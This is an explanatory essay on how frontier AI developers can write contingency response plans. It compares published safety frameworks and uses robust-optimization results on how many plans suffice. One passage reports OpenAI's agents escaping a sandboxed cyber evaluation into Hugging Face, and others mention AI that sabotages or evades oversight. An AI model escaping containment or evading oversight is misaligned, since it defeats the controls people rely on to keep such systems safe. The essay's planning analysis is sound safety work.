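The plan should name the person who starts it and a deputy in case that person cannot be reached. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function." Its internal documents may well name people, but outsiders cannot check who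 had the authority to act.

A deadline should apply to the protective action itself. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed. That commitment doesn't set a deadline for putting a safeguard in place. The developer must also reserve the staff, servers and money needed to meet the deadline, so that another team isn't using them when the plan takes effect.

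A plan that doesn't say when it ends may last until someone important loses patience. Anthropic has committed that, if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Losing the lead would end the delay without making the model any safer. Anthropic defends this condition by arguing that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

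### A sample plan

The following plan is invented. It belongs to a developer whose model is already on sale and has just become much better at cyberattacks.

| Part | Plan: vetted customers only |
|---|---|
| Trigger | In each of two test runs, the model breaks into at least 3 of 20 well-defended practice systems without human guidance. If there is any sign that someone has copied the weights, the plan for stolen weights applies instead. |
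| Actions, in order | 1. Save the logs and stop accepting new customers (within 1 hour).<br>2. Move unvetted customers to the previous model (within 4 hours).<br>3. Inform the national cybersecurity agency, and send any flaws found to the makers of the affected software (within 24 hours).<br>4. Search the past month's logs for attacks (within 7 days). |
| Authority | The head of security starts the plan, or the deputy if the head doesn't answer within 30 minutes. Neither needs approval. The chief executive may order stricter measures but may not cancel the plan. |
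| Deadline | If unvetted customers still have access 4 hours after the second test result, the engineer on duty shuts the model down for everyone. |
| Reserved resources | Three engineers on call, two investigators, enough servers to run the previous model for all customers, 400 customers vetted in advance, and contracts that let the developer change models without notice. |
| Condition for ending | Two outside teams each spend four weeks attacking the new safeguards and fail to get help with a serious attack. The head of security and the board's safety committee then agree in writing. If this has not happened after 90 days, the committee must choose between another 90 days and withdrawal. |

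The developer vets the 400 customers in advance because it would not have time to do so afterwards. If each check takes two hours, the full list takes 800 hours, or almost 17 working days for six reviewers working eight hours a day. A developer can use this kind of arithmetic to identify an unworkable plan before anyone spends money on it.

Requiring two test runs reduces false alarms. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any given system, which the developer considers tolerable, and that all attempts are independent. It would break into 3 or more of the 20 systems in about 32 percent of single runs, but in both of two runs only about 10 percent of the time. The second run also makes the plan slightly less likely to be triggered by a more capable model. A model with a 30 percent success rate would trigger it about 93 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent after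 a single run.

Shutting the model down for everyone is harsher than the planned response, but it is simpler than moving thousands of customers to another model. That makes it a sensible fallback for a developer that is short of time.

### What the published frameworks contain

Companies had been writing safety frameworks for more than two years when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them. It identified nine common elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, thorough testing of what a model can do, a schedule for the tests, accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy.

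All twelve policies included safeguards on deployment, and eleven included security for the weights. METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine and for halting development in eight. Six companies had both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42), and Cohere had neither. METR made this comparison in December 2025, and Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions it used. METR (2025) also offers a free template with sample wording and blanks to fill in, but it does not claim that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

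One can compare the three leading developers' frameworks as sets of plans by counting the responses in each that require different actions. The boundaries between responses are debatable, so the totals below are approximate.

| Framework | Thresholds or situations | Distinct responses | Most clearly specified | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | 4 capability thresholds and 3 situations involving competitors | 7 | Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Exact controls for more capable models |
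| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | 5 critical and 2 lower "tracked" levels | 5 | Recommended security levels | Which safeguards to apply to a new capability |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | 2 levels in each of 3 categories | 2 | The stage at which safeguards must be in place | How much assurance the safeguards must give |

#### Anthropic

The policy's most concrete response is for a model that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, and controls against theft. If a model could replace scarce experts in designing novel weapons, the company will extend these protections to more uses and share policy recommendations with governments.

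The company's plan for misaligned AI, meaning systems that might sabotage human efforts from within, is largely to describe those systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public Risk Reports. The company promises more for automated AI research, including ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work, and an outside review.

Anthropic recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards. The 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment.

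Anthropic's three commitments about competitors don't oblige it to delay when a reckless competitor is close behind, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic will delay if needed when it is clearly ahead, or when every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, but a set of plans needs an action for this case.

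None of the four capability thresholds specifically covers cyberattacks. The developer with the suddenly improved cyber model would therefore find no plan for its situation here, though Anthropic says it handles some risks through other policies.

#### Google

Rijo (2026) confirmed in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still Google's newest framework in late September 2026. The framework's seven levels lead to fewer than seven plans, because the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation share the same recommended security and the same review before release. The recommended security rises when AI has substantially accelerated AI research, and again when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI. Two lighter reviews cover a lower level of weapons risk and models that might evade oversight.

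Google writes its "response plan" after a model reaches an alert threshold, to prepare for later models that reach the critical level. If Google finds that the model is still far from that level and that the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold. Google also says it may wait to choose specific safeguards until a model reaches a critical or tracked level. If a model reaches a critical level that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share information with the authorities. This might include test results and its plans for reducing the risk.

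#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. METR quotes its two main rules. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

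These rules set out when protection must exist, but the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so they aren't much of a commitment. OpenAI (2026) still calls the framework the foundation of its approach, and a separate document on legal requirements has not replaced it. However, Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

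OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company rated a model Critical for the first time in September, after announcing in August that it could not rule the rating out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes more definite procedures. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞, the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. Of all the responses in the three companies' documents, this comes closest to a finished plan, because it has an observable trigger and a definite action, and no manager has to agree first.

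#### How much to leave open

The companies have reasons for leaving details open. Anthropic found lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid," and in 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because its most accurate tests changed so often. If a developer commits to one kind of classifier, ways to defeat it may be widely known within a year.

This is a good argument for leaving the choice of classifier open, but a much weaker one for leaving secure storage, vetting and legal authority open, because these take a long time to arrange and remain useful as the details of the threat change. The developer can decide these now, along with the result a safeguard must achieve, and choose the technique later. Google does something like this when it names a security level for each critical capability but lets the concrete measures change. But it weakens the requirement by allowing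 itself to judge a different level adequate.

### Four ways to slow AI development

Some threats come from the speed of AI development more than from any one model. If AI systems take over AI research, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than developers can build safeguards. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, set out four options for pacing development: a pause, minimum shares of computing power, a lag on the models used for research, and a monthly limit on risk. A developer could turn any of these into a complete response plan by adding a trigger and the other missing parts. All the figures in this discussion are invented.

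A pause is the easiest plan to define and probably the most expensive. The developer needs saved copies of unfinished models, useful work for its researchers, and a clear rule for starting again. Because a false alarm would cost so much, a pause also needs a more reliable trigger than a milder plan does.

A developer might reserve at least a quarter of its chips for safety research and leave the rest for other work. If its total number of chips doubled in a year, other work could still have $0.75\times2=1.5$ times as much computing power as before the rule, so a fixed share may do more to help safety research keep up than to slow everything else. Accountants would need rules written beforehand for deciding what counts as safety research, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

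Under a lag, researchers might have to use models at least six months old for AI research. If the newest model's usefulness for research doubles every six months, the models they use would be at most half as useful as the newest one. If it doubles every three months, they would be at most a quarter as useful. The restriction therefore tightens as progress accelerates, even if nobody measures the acceleration. The developer would have to keep old models running and detect employees who use the new one. It would also have to decide whether to exempt safety researchers, and an exemption would tempt other teams to describe their work as safety research.

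A monthly risk limit leaves the developer free to choose how it stays within the limit. If the chance of catastrophe in each month is $r$, provided none has happened earlier, the chance over $n$ months is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

A risk limit of 0.1 percent a month allows a total risk of about 1.2 percent over a year and 5.8 percent over five years, so the developer needs a limit on the total as well. A greater difficulty is that experience can't show whether an estimate of 0.1 percent is right. If one expert estimates 0.1 percent and another estimates 1 percent, the first estimate would let development continue and the second would stop it.

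A developer that can prepare only two of these plans could reasonably choose a lag for moderate acceleration and a pause for severe acceleration. Both need a control that blocks researchers from using the newest model, so preparing the second plan takes less additional work.

### How plans fail in practice

Suppose that the vetting plan needs six security engineers, the plan for stolen weights needs five, and the developer employs eight. The developer could carry out either plan alone, but if a thief copied the weights in the same week that the model failed its cyber test, the two plans together would need eleven engineers. Sharing engineers between plans looks efficient in the K-adaptability formula because the developer uses only one plan at a time. To prepare for both emergencies, the developer can hire three more engineers, or decide now which plan goes first and how the other can proceed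 with fewer people. It should also add the double emergency to its uncertainty set, because otherwise the worst-case calculation will never reveal the shortage.

Routine work and emergency response compete for the same people, so staff who can barely keep up with scheduled tests will have little time for an emergency. Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

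A plan can also fail because it depends on other organizations. A developer that sells its model through a cloud company may need that company to switch it off, and a contract that promises help on the next business day is of little use on a Friday night. If a plan requires three outside organizations, and each independently does its part 90 percent of the time, all three will succeed only $0.9^3$, or about 73 percent, of the time. The developer should get each promise in writing and, where possible, have a cruder action it can take alone.

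Plans that depend on rivals are even harder to carry out, because rivals may gain from refusing to cooperate. Google recommends its highest level of security for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, but insists that the whole field must adopt that level. Anthropic's commitments about competitors require strong evidence of what those competitors are doing, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a commitment applies. A developer that plans to stop only if its rivals also stop therefore needs a second plan for when they don't, and a date by which it must choose between the two.

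A plan can also look sound and still fail because nobody has tested it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that should have contained them. OpenAI concluded that sandboxing, which isolates a model from other systems, should not be its only defense. It now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from its training systems or reach the live internet.

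Such tests can show whether the barriers hold, but not whether employees will respond well when the barriers fail. To test that, the developer has to announce a false alarm, preferably at an inconvenient hour, and time the response. A stop that takes 35 seconds to execute still takes almost an hour if the manager who must order it doesn't answer the phone for 50 minutes. The developer in the sample plan could practice by moving 1 percent of its unvetted customers to the previous model. If even that takes six hours, the four-hour deadline is unrealistic, and the developer should either build a faster way to move customers or plan to shut the model down first.

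## How many plans are enough

Every plan a developer keeps ready needs staff, rehearsals and approval, so the developer has to decide when to stop adding plans. The right number depends mainly on whether the threat can make some plans unworkable. If it can, the developer may need every plan it could possibly write. If the threat changes only what each plan costs, a few plans often do as well as the fully adaptive response.

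### When the threat changes only costs

Suppose a developer knows its cyber model is dangerous, but not whether the danger will come from customers who misuse it or thieves who copy the weights. Let $\xi$ be the share of the danger that comes from theft, from 0 to 1. The developer has three possible plans, with the following invented costs.

| Plan | Cost | At ξ = 0 | At ξ = 0.5 | At ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
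| Lock down the weights | 60 − 50ξ | 60 | 35 | 10 |
| Vet customers | 10 + 50ξ | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A developer that may keep only one plan should choose halting, which never costs more than 40. A developer that may keep two should choose lockdown and vetting. It then vets customers when $\xi$ is below 0.5 and locks down the weights when $\xi$ is above 0.5, and its worst-case cost is 35, at $\xi = 0.5$. Adding halting as a third plan doesn't lower the worst case, because halting costs 40 at that point. Two plans therefore match the worst-case cost of full adaptation. Halting is the best single plan but isn't in the best pair, so the developer can't find that pair by starting with halting and adding a second plan.

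Kurtz proves a general version of this result. Let $n$ be the number of unknown quantities in the threat description, and let $\operatorname{opt}(K)$ be the lowest worst-case cost that any preparation and K plans can achieve. Then $n+1$ plans are enough to match full adaptation if two conditions hold:

- The uncertainty set is convex, which means that it contains every threat lying between two of its members.
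- The cost of each plan is continuous and concave in the unknowns. That is, the cost at the midpoint between two threats is at least the average of the costs at those threats.

All three costs in the table are straight lines, which count as concave. The number of plans a developer needs does not depend on how many are available, provided that number is finite. A developer with one unknown and a thousand possible plans still needs only two. With $n+1$ plans, the best preparation is also the same as under full adaptation, so the developer loses nothing by preparing for a short list.

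To see why, fix the preparation and imagine an opponent who picks the threat. The opponent wants the largest number $z$ such that every available plan costs at least $z$:

$$\max_{\xi,\,z}\; z \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,y,\xi)\ge z\ \text{ for every available plan } y.$$

The opponent chooses $n+1$ numbers: the $n$ unknowns and $z$. Each available plan adds one constraint, and concavity makes each constraint convex. In a convex problem with $n+1$ variables, at most $n+1$ constraints determine the best value, so the developer can discard the plans behind the others without letting the opponent raise $z$. In the table, the opponent chooses $\xi$ and $z$, and the lines for lockdown and vetting limit $z$ to 35, where they cross. The constraint from halting has no effect there.

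Kurtz also shows that the theorem's number is at most one too high. In his example there are $n$ plans, and their uncertain costs are never negative and always sum to 1. A decision maker who keeps all the plans has a worst-case cost of $1/n$, which occurs when every plan costs the same. If one plan is missing, the opponent can divide the whole cost evenly among the others, which raises the worst case to $1/(n-1)$. With four plans, dropping one raises the worst case from 0.25 to 0.33. The theorem's number is exactly right here if one counts only the unknowns that can vary freely, since three of the four costs determine the fourth.

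The number of plans therefore depends on how many things vary independently. Kurtz applies the theorem to an investor whose projects all depend on a few risk factors, and the number of plans is the number of factors plus one, however many projects there are. Likewise, a developer might list the possible harm to banks, hospitals and power companies as three unknowns, but they count as one if all three depend linearly on how well the model finds software flaws.

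The result still holds even if the developer learns only part of the threat description. The developer might, for example, pay in advance for a thorough test of the model's cyber skills but not for a study of what rivals have built, and then have to assume the worst about the rivals. Kurtz shows that $n+1$ plans are still enough when the decision maker chooses beforehand which unknowns to investigate, at least for costs that are linear in the unknowns.

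### When plans consist of a few measures

A developer with many unknowns can sometimes manage with fewer than $n+1$ plans. Suppose each plan is one of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no measures: vet customers, move the weights, stop training. Hanasusanto and colleagues prove that, for linear costs, the developer never needs more plans than the number of measures plus one, so four are enough even if the threat description has twenty unknowns. Linear costs require the cost of a plan to be the sum of the costs of its measures, so the result doesn't apply if the measures interact, for example if moving the weights costs much less while training is stopped.

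Kurtz (2021), in *Approximation Guarantees for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty*, explains such results through mixtures of plans. For linear costs, the worst-case cost of the best K plans equals the worst-case cost of the best weighted average of K plans. In the table above, an equal mixture of lockdown and vetting costs

$$\tfrac12(60-50\xi)+\tfrac12(10+50\xi)=35$$

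whatever $\xi$ is. A theorem by the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory then limits the number of ingredients. If each plan consists of $m$ yes-or-no measures, at most $m+1$ plans can reproduce any mixture. Kurtz reduces this to $m$ for problems without a preparation stage.

Some developers could carry out a mixture, such as by splitting a security budget equally between protecting the weights and vetting customers. If half of each measure gave half the protection at half the cost, one blended plan would have the same worst-case cost as two separate plans. The separate plans would still do better against most threats; for example, when all the danger comes from customers, vetting costs 10 and the blend costs 35. Many decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights, don't allow a blend.

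### What a smaller set can lose

A developer with four unknowns may not be able to keep five plans. If the two conditions hold and similar plans have similar costs, Kurtz shows that the loss from keeping only K plans is limited:

$$\operatorname{opt}(K)-\operatorname{opt}(n+1)\;\le\; C\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n+1}{K}\right).$$

The constant $C$ is the product of two numbers. One is the Lipschitz constant, the most the cost can change per unit of distance between two plans. The other is the diameter of the set of plans, the distance between the two plans that differ most. $C$ is therefore at least the biggest difference in cost between any two plans under the same threat.

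The proof starts from the best mixture of $n+1$ plans, keeps the K plans with the largest weights, and moves the weight of the dropped plans to the last plan kept. The extra cost is at most $C$ times the weight moved. Since the weights sum to 1, the $j$th largest is at most $1/j$, and adding up these limits for the dropped plans gives the logarithm.

The same argument gives a tighter limit. The K largest of $n+1$ weights make up at least $K/(n+1)$ of the total, so the dropped weight is at most $1-K/(n+1)$. For four unknowns, the two limits are as follows.

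| Plans kept | Kurtz's limit on the loss | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61C | 0.80C |
| 2 | 0.92C | 0.60C |
| 3 | 0.51C | 0.40C |
| 4 | 0.22C | 0.20C |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Kurtz's limit for a single plan is uninformative, because any plan does at most $C$ worse than the best plan for the same threat. The limits become useful when $K$ is close to $n+1$. For example, a developer willing to lose $0.5C$ would keep four plans under Kurtz's formula and three under the tighter one.

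Actual losses can be far below either limit. In the example of theft and misuse, the costs of two plans differ by as much as 50, so $C$ is at least 50. For a single plan, Kurtz's limit is then at least 35 and the tighter limit at least 25, but the actual loss is 5. A developer should therefore calculate the loss directly if it can estimate the cost of each plan, and use the formula only if it can't.

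Experiments support the same conclusion, though they come from logistics. Hanasusanto and colleagues generated supply networks with up to 40 customers with unknown individual demands. In theory, about 40 plans are needed to guarantee a match with full adaptation. In the largest networks with the tighter limits on demand, the gap between the cost of the best set of plans the computer found and the lowest cost it could not rule out averaged 8.71 percent with two plans, 5.31 percent with three and 3.62 percent with four. The computer ran out of time on all of these cases, so part of the gap may reflect unfinished calculation. Still, four plans came within a few percent of a standard that might have required ten times as many, and adding the fourth plan narrowed the gap about half as much as adding the third.

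### When n + 1 is too few

A developer's threat description will often violate the conditions of the theorem. The easiest violation to overlook is a yes-or-no unknown. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether thieves have its weights or whether a rival has the same capability. It can write four plans, one for each combination of answers, and a plan incurs a penalty of 10 for each answer it gets wrong. If the developer keeps all four plans, one of them always has a penalty of 0. If it keeps only three and the missing combination turns out to be the true one, its best remaining plan gets one answer wrong and incurs a penalty of 10. The theorem's number for two unknowns is three, but it doesn't apply here because yes-or-no unknowns have no intermediate values.

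Treating the answers as matters of degree would restore convexity but lead the developer to prepare too few plans. Under a fictional threat halfway between all four combinations, every plan costs 10, so full adaptation also has a worst-case cost of 10. Two plans for opposite combinations have the same worst-case cost. The developer would therefore stop at two plans, even though four would reduce its real worst-case cost to zero.

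*The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (2026) notes that, for a finite list of threats, having one plan per threat always works as well as full adaptation. A list of 24 threats could require 24 plans, but one plan will usually serve several threats.

A developer can often do better by separating the yes-or-no unknowns from the graded ones and applying Kurtz's theorem to each combination of yes-or-no answers. Of the unknowns listed earlier, the severity of the harm and the date when a rival will have the capability are graded, while whether the weights have escaped and whether the harm is reversible are yes-or-no. If the weights are secure, both graded unknowns remain, so three plans are enough for each answer about reversibility, making six. If the weights have escaped, somebody else already has the capability, so severity is the only graded unknown left. Two plans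 are enough for each answer about reversibility, which adds four. The developer therefore needs at most ten plans, provided the costs are concave in severity and timing.

#### Harm that accelerates

Concavity fails when harm grows faster and faster with severity. A model that can disable ten power stations might do far more than ten times the damage of a model that can disable one, because the whole grid could collapse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can prepare for a severity of 0, 0.5 or 1, and that the loss under each plan is 100 times the square of the difference between the severity it was written for and the actual severity.

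The best single plan is the middle one, with a worst-case cost of $100\times0.5^2=25$. Adding either end plan leaves the worst case at 25, because the opposite end of the range is still 0.5 from the nearest plan. Using only the two end plans also gives a worst case of 25, since the middle of the range is 0.5 from both. With all three plans, no severity is more than 0.25 from a plan, and the worst-case cost falls to 6.25. Even with only one unknown, a developer that stopped adding plans as soon as one failed to help would stop too early, because the second plan doesn't reduce the worst case but the third does.

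Accelerating harm doesn't always cause this problem. If monitoring costs $100s^2$, restricting access $20+40s^2$ and halting $50+5s^2$, all three costs are straight lines in $t=s^2$, which the developer can treat as the unknown. This works whenever the costs of all the plans are straight lines in the same continuous function of severity. With several unknowns, the developer also has to check that the transformed uncertainty set is still convex. The substitution fails in the previous example because each plan's cost depends on the distance from a different point.

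#### Regret and average cost

Kurtz's theorem concerns worst-case cost, so a developer that judges plans by regret, the extra cost compared with the best available plan, can't rely on it. In the earlier choice between monitoring at a cost of $100s$, restricting access at $20+40s$ and halting at $50+5s$, halting alone has a worst-case cost of 55. Full adaptation can't improve on that, because halting is the cheapest plan at the highest severity. One plan is therefore enough by worst-case cost, but the largest regret from halting alone is quite different from the largest regret under full adaptation.

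| Plans kept | Largest regret | Severity at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict only | 20 | 0 |
| Restrict and halt | 20 | 0 |
| Monitor and halt | 11.6 | 0.53 |
| Monitor and restrict | 5 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | All |

With one unknown, $n+1$ is two, but the best pair of plans still has a regret of 5. Each plan's cost is a straight line, but the lowest cost available at each severity is concave because it follows whichever line is lowest. A plan's regret is its cost minus that lowest cost, so it curves upward, which the theorem does not allow. To bring regret down to zero, a developer must keep every plan that is the only best choice under some threat.

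Keeping regret small may require far fewer plans. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) studies sequences of decisions with partly random results, where the decision-maker can prepare K policies before learning which version of the problem is real. Across its benchmarks, the first few extra policies captured much of the benefit of full adaptation. This is the most relevant evidence for a developer that cares about regret, but the pattern may not hold outside those benchmarks. In the table above, adding a second plan reduces regret from 20 to 5, but only if the developer picks the right pair.

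Minimizing average cost can require many more plans than minimizing worst-case cost. Hanasusanto and colleagues give an example in which each yes-or-no measure turns out either to cost 1 or to save 1, with equal probability. The best response is to use only the measures that save. Ten measures have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ equally likely outcomes, each with a different best plan, so reaching the lowest possible average takes all 1,024 plans. One plan is enough to minimize the worst-case cost. Using none of the measures always costs 0, and even full adaptation can't do better than 0 when every measure costs 1.

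### When some threats make plans unworkable

The number of plans needed can grow much faster when the threat determines which plans work. Suppose attackers may try to steal a model's weights or get past its safeguards against misuse. Let $a$ be the level of security needed to stop the theft and $b$ the level of safeguards needed to stop the misuse, each between 0 and 10. A plan provides a whole-number level of each, and its cost is the sum of the two levels. It works only if it provides security of at least $a$ and safeguards of at least $b$.

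If the attackers can be at full strength on both sides at once, one plan is enough. It has to provide level 10 of both, at a cost of 20, the same as full adaptation would cost against the worst threat. Kurtz proves more generally that a single plan matches full adaptation under three conditions: the plans' costs don't depend on the threat, each plan contributes a fixed amount to each requirement, and each requirement has its own unknowns, which can take their worst values at the same time. Every other threat is then easier to handle than the combined worst one.

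Extra plans become valuable if the attackers have limited resources, so that $a+b$ can't exceed 10. A single plan must still provide security 10 and safeguards 10, because either kind of attack might come at full strength. With two plans, the developer can provide security 10 and safeguards 5, or security 5 and safeguards 10. For any attack within that limit, at least one of these plans is enough, and each costs 15. More plans reduce the worst-case cost as follows.

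| Plans kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 20 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The reason is easiest to see for attackers who use all their resources, so that $a+b=10$. A plan that costs $10+w$ can stop only those attacks for which $a$ falls within an interval of length $w$. Together, K plans must cover the range from 0 to 10, so at least one of them needs a $w$ of at least $10/K$, rounded up to a whole number. Full adaptation costs 11, because levels of 4.5 and 5.5, for example, round up to 5 and 6. Matching that cost requires $w=1$, so the developer needs ten plans even though it has only two unknowns.

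#### Counting regions

Kurtz obtains a limit for such cases by dividing the uncertainty set into regions in which the same plans stay workable. More exactly, each region is convex, and every plan either works throughout it or works nowhere in it. Within a region the developer can discard the plans that don't work. The threat then affects only the costs of the others, and if these are concave, $n+1$ plans are enough for that region. With R regions, the developer needs at most

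$$\min\{\,R\,(n+1),\ \text{number of available plans}\,\}.$$

If the costs don't depend on the threat, the developer needs only the cheapest workable plan in each region, and Kurtz's limit falls from $R(n+1)$ to $R$. In the example of theft and misuse, the boundaries between regions lie at whole-number levels of $a$ and $b$. They divide the attacks that the attackers can carry out into $1+2+\dots+10=55$ regions, so the limit is 55 plans. That is fewer than the 121 possible plans, in which each level can be any whole number from 0 to 10, but many more than the ten the developer needs.

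The limit can be too high even in very small problems. Kurtz describes one with two unknowns and two yes-or-no measures, whose requirements divide the uncertainty set into three regions. Using both measures works in all three regions, and in one region nothing else works. If costs are fixed, no set of plans can have a lower worst-case cost than always using both measures. One plan is therefore enough for the worst case, although the limit is three.

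The number of regions grows quickly as the developer adds requirements, because each requirement of each plan can add a boundary through the uncertainty set. With one unknown, ten boundaries create at most 11 regions. With two unknowns, ten straight boundaries can create up to 56, and multiplying by $n+1=3$ gives a limit of 168 plans. For a company that assigns customers to five facilities, Kurtz's limit is 10 billion plans with 10 customers, although only about 9.8 million assignments exist. With 50 customers, the limit is about $3.1\times10^{13}$ plans, compared with $8.9\times10^{34}$ assignments. The second limit is mathematically significant because it excludes nearly all the possibilities, but it still leaves far more plans than a board could approve.

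No smaller limit holds for every problem, because some problems require every available plan. Hanasusanto and colleagues prove that a decision maker with any smaller number of plans can do strictly worse than full adaptation. Even one unknown can make the number large. For example, severity might range from 0 to 4, and the developer might have four plans, each workable only within a different interval of length 1. Below its interval, a plan would cut off customers more harshly than the law allows, and above it, the plan would be too weak. A developer that leaves out any of the four has no workable plan for part of the range.

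If the developer can't keep $n+1$ plans for every region, it should keep at least one for each. Kurtz shows that with $s$ plans per region, the loss is at most $C\ln((n+1)/s)$, under the same condition on how costs vary between plans. With one unknown and four regions, eight plans match full adaptation and four lose at most $0.69C$. With fewer plans than regions, this bound no longer applies, and the developer will have no response to some threats unless one plan happens to work in several regions.

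### When a response can take any value

So far the number of possible plans has been finite. A developer that can set a usage limit or a level of monitoring anywhere on a continuous scale has infinitely many. If the theft and misuse example allows fractional levels, the worst-case cost of K plans becomes $10+10/K$, compared with 10 for full adaptation. No finite set of plans reaches 10, but the developer can get as close as it likes by adding more. Ten plans come within 1, and a hundred come within 0.1.

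Bertsimas and Caramanis (2010) claimed that plan sets converge in this way, but the continuity condition they relied on was too weak. It required that, for every threat and any chosen margin, some preparation and response come within that margin of the best possible cost and stay workable when the threat changes slightly. *Finite adaptability in two-stage robust optimization* (Kedad-Sidhoum, Medvedev and Meunier, 2023) gave two counterexamples. The condition allows a different preparation for each threat, but the decision maker must choose one preparation before knowing which threat it will face.

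Their first counterexample has a single unknown, $\omega$, between 0 and 1. Full adaptation has a loss of 0, but only because the response can be set to exactly $10/(\omega+2)$, which is different for every threat. In a finite set of plans, at least one response has to serve two different threats. The constraints then force the decision maker into another preparation, which raises the loss to 2 however many plans the set contains. In their second counterexample, full adaptation again has a loss of 0, but no finite set of plans contains a workable response to every threat.

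Kedad-Sidhoum and colleagues repaired the result by strengthening the condition. For any chosen margin, one preparation must now serve for all threats. Given that preparation, each threat must have a response that comes within that margin of the best possible result and stays workable for all sufficiently similar threats. In the proof, each response covers a small neighborhood of threats. Because the uncertainty set is closed and bounded, finitely many of these neighborhoods cover all of it, and the developer keeps one response for each. If the problem has no preparation stage, the old and new conditions are the same, so the original claim holds.

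A cheap preparation that works only with a perfectly tuned response is therefore a warning sign. For example, a developer might save money on monitoring by relying on a usage limit that must match the severity of the threat exactly. If it wrote a few limits in advance, it would still have to buy the better monitoring, and adding more limits would not change that.

The convergence proof also gives no rate, so the developer can't use it to work out how many plans it needs. Kurtz cites a discouraging 2018 result by El Housni and Goyal for responses that vary continuously. If the number of plans grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, no guarantee better than a factor of $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ is possible in general, where $m$ is the number of requirements and $\varepsilon$ is any positive number. So in the hardest problems with 20 requirements, a plan set of reasonable size could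 cost nearly 20 times as much as full adaptation.

*Scalable Finite Adaptability via Polyhedral Partition and Learning* (2026) proves convergence under mild conditions for plan sets that divide the uncertainty set into flat-sided regions. It also observes that a larger set of roughly optimized plans can do better than a smaller set of perfectly optimized ones. For a developer, this is a reason to draft a third plan before spending another month on the details of the first two. But "roughly optimized" refers to the choice of actions, so a third plan without staff to carry it out would add nothing.

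### What a developer can infer

A developer needs only two plans if it has one graded unknown, its plans always stay workable, harm doesn't accelerate, and it cares only about the worst case. But the two plans it already has may not be the right two. In the first example, keeping lockdown and halting gives a worst-case loss of 40, the same as halting alone. The theorem guarantees only that some pair reaches 35, and the developer still has to find that pair.

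Before counting unknowns, the developer should check whether any threat would leave it without a workable plan. The rule of $n+1$ plans does not prevent this, and a missing plan can lead to far greater losses than an imperfectly matched one. Once a single plan covers every threat, the developer can choose its remaining plans to do the same job at lower cost.

Keeping enough plans to match full adaptation is rarely worthwhile, because each plan needs regular drills and updates, which the formulas treat as free. Suppose the developer facing limited attackers spends 2 on keeping each plan ready. Two plans then have the lowest total, 19, compared with 22 for one plan and 20 for three. If keeping a plan ready costs only 0.5, five plans are best, with a total of 14.5, compared with 16 for ten. A developer can compare the options by calculating the worst-case cost for one plan, two plans and so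 on. It should check several sizes before stopping, since a third plan may help even when the second did not.

Extra plans also help only if the developer can tell the threats apart. If it can't distinguish the ninth threat from the tenth, a separate plan for the tenth adds little.

The number of responses in a company's published framework is also weak evidence of how well prepared the company is. OpenAI's framework contains about two distinct responses and Anthropic's about seven. Two could be enough if severity were the only unknown and both responses could always be carried out, but seven could be too few if a stolen model made most of them useless. An outsider would need the company's estimates of how much loss to expect from each response under each threat, and a list of the threats that would make each response fail, to judge whether either number is enough.

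## Choosing the plans from a table of scenarios

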